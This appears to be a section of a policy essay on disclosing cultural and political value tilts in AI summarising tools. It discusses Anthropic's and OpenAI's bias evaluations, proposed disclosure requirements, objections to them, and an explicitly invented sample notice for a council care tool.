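In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which describe the backgrounds of the people whose language a dataset contains and of those who labelled it. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that give a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups. A data statement for GPT-3 would have shown how much of its training text was English, but not how the model would summarise a French report on secularism. A model card could include a test of value drift, but the format doesn't require one. Both documents also describe a dataset or model before a company adds its own instructions.

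Developers have since published rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) refers to the company's Model Spec, under which ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits the company has trained into its models. One is to respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". This is close to a statement about cultural values, but it does not specify whose traditions. Another is to treat people's free choice on high-stakes political questions as a core value. A model that extended this principle to family decisions would be favoring choice over duty.

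Both companies have also tested their models for political bias.

| | Anthropic, November 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, each pair written from opposing sides | About 500 on 100 topics, each topic with five political slants |
| Faults counted | Unequal help, ignoring opposing views, refusing to answer | Dismissing or inflaming the user's view, giving opinions, one-sided coverage, refusing to answer |
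| Grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |
| Main result | Even-handedness of 94% to 97% for four models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 | Bias scores about 30% lower for GPT-5 than for earlier models |
| Main setting | American politics, one reply at a time | American English |

Newer models have replaced the ones tested, but the methods show what a disclosure about values can contain. OpenAI's method is more relevant to cultural values because its questions cover parenting and gender roles and it counts one-sided coverage as a fault. It could mark down a summary that kept the case for leaving home but left out the case for staying.

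Neither company's main score shows which side a model favored. Llama 4's 66%, for example, shows only that it often treated the two sides unequally. The tests also compare American liberals with American conservatives, who may agree on matters that divide Americans from people elsewhere. A model could score 100% by writing equally good arguments for both sides, even if it assumed in each that a marriage concerns only the couple. OpenAI reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but this doesn't show how strong they are there.

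In both cases, a company's model graded the company's own products. Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude's judgement of even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they both miss the same problem. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. For cultural values, people from the populations concerned should check at least a sample of the grades.

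### Six possible requirements

A disclosure should include **a link to the source**, mainly so that readers can check a single summary for invented facts and changes of emphasis. Many tools link each sentence of a summary to its source, but these links don't show what was left out. Alessa and colleagues found that models give more weight to the beginning of a text, so later passages may be omitted. The link should therefore open the whole document, ideally with the unused passages marked.

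A disclosure should state **the model version and the language tested**, so that a buying organisation can tell whether the supplier's results apply to its own service. A council that serves Bengali speakers, for example, would learn little from a test in English. Results for one model may not predict even the direction of a change in another. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, writing in the local language seemed to move Gemini's advice towards personal autonomy and Claude's towards deference to local culture.

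A disclosure should name the populations the model's values were compared with, along with the survey, the year and the exact questions. This matters most for recommendations, because a summary can be compared with its source. A buyer could use this information to tell when a claim of neutrality really means closeness to American averages. Readers can spot the mismatched questions in the ten-country audit only because it printed the question numbers.

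A disclosure should state **the direction and size of any tilt, with its uncertainty**. The buyer needs this most, because no single summary shows the pattern. Suppose a tester runs 200 texts that put family duty first and 200 that put personal choice first. The tool reverses the priority in 30 of the first set and 10 of the second. The tilt towards choice is 15% − 5%, or 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16. Any comparison between groups of people should also include a figure for the whole population, since a positionality portrait can miss an error that affects everyone.

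A disclosure should contain the **instructions that set values**, because buyers and affected people need these to detect a tilt that someone chose, such as the instruction to present business loans in terms of their benefits. This is also the only item on the list with experimental support among ordinary users, from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. A developer's published rules can't replace these instructions, because companies that build products on Claude can configure it to reflect other values. Suppliers may not want to publish every instruction, but they could publish those that determine what a summary keeps or puts first. Someone independent would have to compare the published instructions with those actually in use.

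A disclosure should give the affected person **a way to contest a decision**, so that they can correct an error that every earlier check missed. This works only if the organisation keeps the original record until the time for a challenge has passed. People may also be slow to object. Across four studies, *For Me or Against Me?* found that people thought unfavourable decisions were fairer, and accepted them more readily, when they came from an AI rather than a person. An organisation could therefore send people the summary before it decides and ask what is missing.

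### Four objections

One objection is that users ignore notices. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of the people who saw only the AI label remembered it afterwards, so inattention doesn't explain why the label failed. But they saw it once, in a study that required them to continue the conversation. A social worker who sees the same notice forty times a week will probably stop reading it. Suppliers should therefore give the details to the buyer, who reads them once before making a choice that affects every file. Readers could get a warning only on subjects where tests have found bias.

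Critics can also argue that the measurements are too noisy, as they often were on the cultural map. Publishing the interval lets buyers see when a supplier doesn't know the answer, but it doesn't stop suppliers from benefiting from noise. With only 20 texts in each group, error rates of 15% and 5% would give an interval for the difference of about −8 to 28 points, and the supplier could truthfully report no significant tilt. A disclosure rule would need to set a minimum number of texts or a maximum width for the interval.

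The objection that values vary with the prompt is more serious for a chatbot than for a summarizing tool. Anthropic found that a model's standing instructions can noticeably affect how even-handed it is. A summarizing tool usually sends the same instructions every time, so a tester can use those same instructions and retest when they change. A chatbot's supplier could report the range of results over typical prompts. If the range runs from a strong tilt towards duty to a strong tilt towards choice, the supplier should report that it found no stable tilt.

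The hardest objection to answer is that notices shift responsibility onto users. A woman who applies for care cannot fix the model and may never see its summary, yet the council could cite its notice if she complains. Apple's advice to verify information also shifts responsibility onto users.

A rule could reduce this problem by stating that a notice doesn't excuse a fault the supplier knew about and could have fixed. It could also require organisations to record what they did about any bias they disclose. Disclosure can also put pressure on whoever is behind the system. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

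### Is there something better than a notice?

An organisation could show the source passage beside the summary, so that readers don't have to follow a link. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw AI summaries were less likely to click on other links. In their own experiment, when a summary contradicted customer reviews, people who read both sided more with the reviews.

The experiment used short reviews, but a two-hour care interview is too long to show beside its summary. Someone has to choose which passages to show, and if the model that wrote the summary chooses them, it may leave the family's obligations out of both. Reading the original first would protect readers better, but it would also remove most of the time saved.

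Many organisations rely on human review instead. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared two designs for decision tools in an experiment with 290 people. People accepted weaker evidence before reaching a judgement when a tool offered a recommendation than when it helped them examine hypotheses. Their overall performance was the same with both designs, but they made different errors, and experts were as susceptible as novices. A council that measured only the accuracy of reviewed decisions might therefore miss the tool's influence.

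Reviewers can also follow a biased tool closely. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring study, about race, not culture, in which people with a biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, people chose equally across groups. Reviewers would be more likely to catch bias if they knew what to look for. "Check whether the summary gives the person's reasons for refusing help" is more useful than a general instruction to check for bias, but the organisation would need test results to write it.

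Testing before purchase protects people who never read a notice. New York City already requires something similar for hiring. According to *BiasLab*, employers there cannot use automated hiring tools without a public, independent bias audit that covers characteristics including sex. A comparable rule for care or asylum tools could require the audit to cover value drift as well.

Buyers cannot count on fixing a bad result with a better prompt. Röttger and colleagues explicitly told models to preserve a writer's position, but this did not significantly reduce their tendency to make opinions seem more extreme. Scoring several drafts and picking the least distorting one did reduce unwanted distortions, but writers liked the results less. A council that chose between tools by asking staff which summaries they preferred might therefore buy the one that distorts more.

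Testing should come first because it can remove a bias that the other measures leave for someone to notice. But a test covers only a sample, so it won't show how the model handled one person's words. For decisions about care or asylum, people would still need access to the source and a way to object. A disclosure is most useful as the public record of the test, so that outsiders can check the test and reviewers know what specific problems to look for.

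### An invented notice

The following notice is for an imaginary council tool that summarizes conversations about care. The model, figures and dates are all invented.

> A language model, Model X version 3, wrote this summary of your conversation on 4 November. You can read the full transcript here. We tested this version in English and have no results for other languages or for conversations with an interpreter. The model sometimes makes personal choice seem more important than family duty when the speaker put duty first. It did this in 30 of 200 test conversations and made the opposite change in 10 of 200. We estimate the difference at 10 percentage points, probably between 4 and 16. People from the communities we serve judged which value came first in each conversation and summary. We tell the model to record what help you need and who gives it now. We do not tell it to record your reasons.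 If something important is missing, you can tell us until 2 December. Someone who did not approve the summary will compare it with the transcript before we decide. We will keep both until any appeal is over.

The fifth line might have helped the woman in Newcastle who said her daughter looked after her "as a daughter should". She would have learned from it that the council had not asked the model to keep those words. The council could also change the instruction, and writing the notice might prompt it to do so.

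| Line | Testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Version and transcript | Check regularly that the named version is the one in use and that each link opens the right transcript in full |
| 2. Languages | Repeat the whole test in each language, with separate results for interpreted conversations |
| 3. Tilt | Run at least 200 matched pairs of conversations with the council's real instructions, and repeat after any change to the model or instructions |
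| 4. Judges | Have several people judge each text separately, without knowing which version it comes from, and publish how often they agree |
| 5. Instructions | Compare summaries of the same transcripts with and without a request to record reasons |
| 6. Objections | Remove an important statement from some trial summaries, with volunteers' consent, and count how many people notice and get it restored |

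The council should also test whether the notice changes decisions. It could give care managers the same flawed summary, some with the third line and some without, and ask what help they would offer. It would record how many opened the transcript and how many still offered daytime care to someone who had asked only for help at night.
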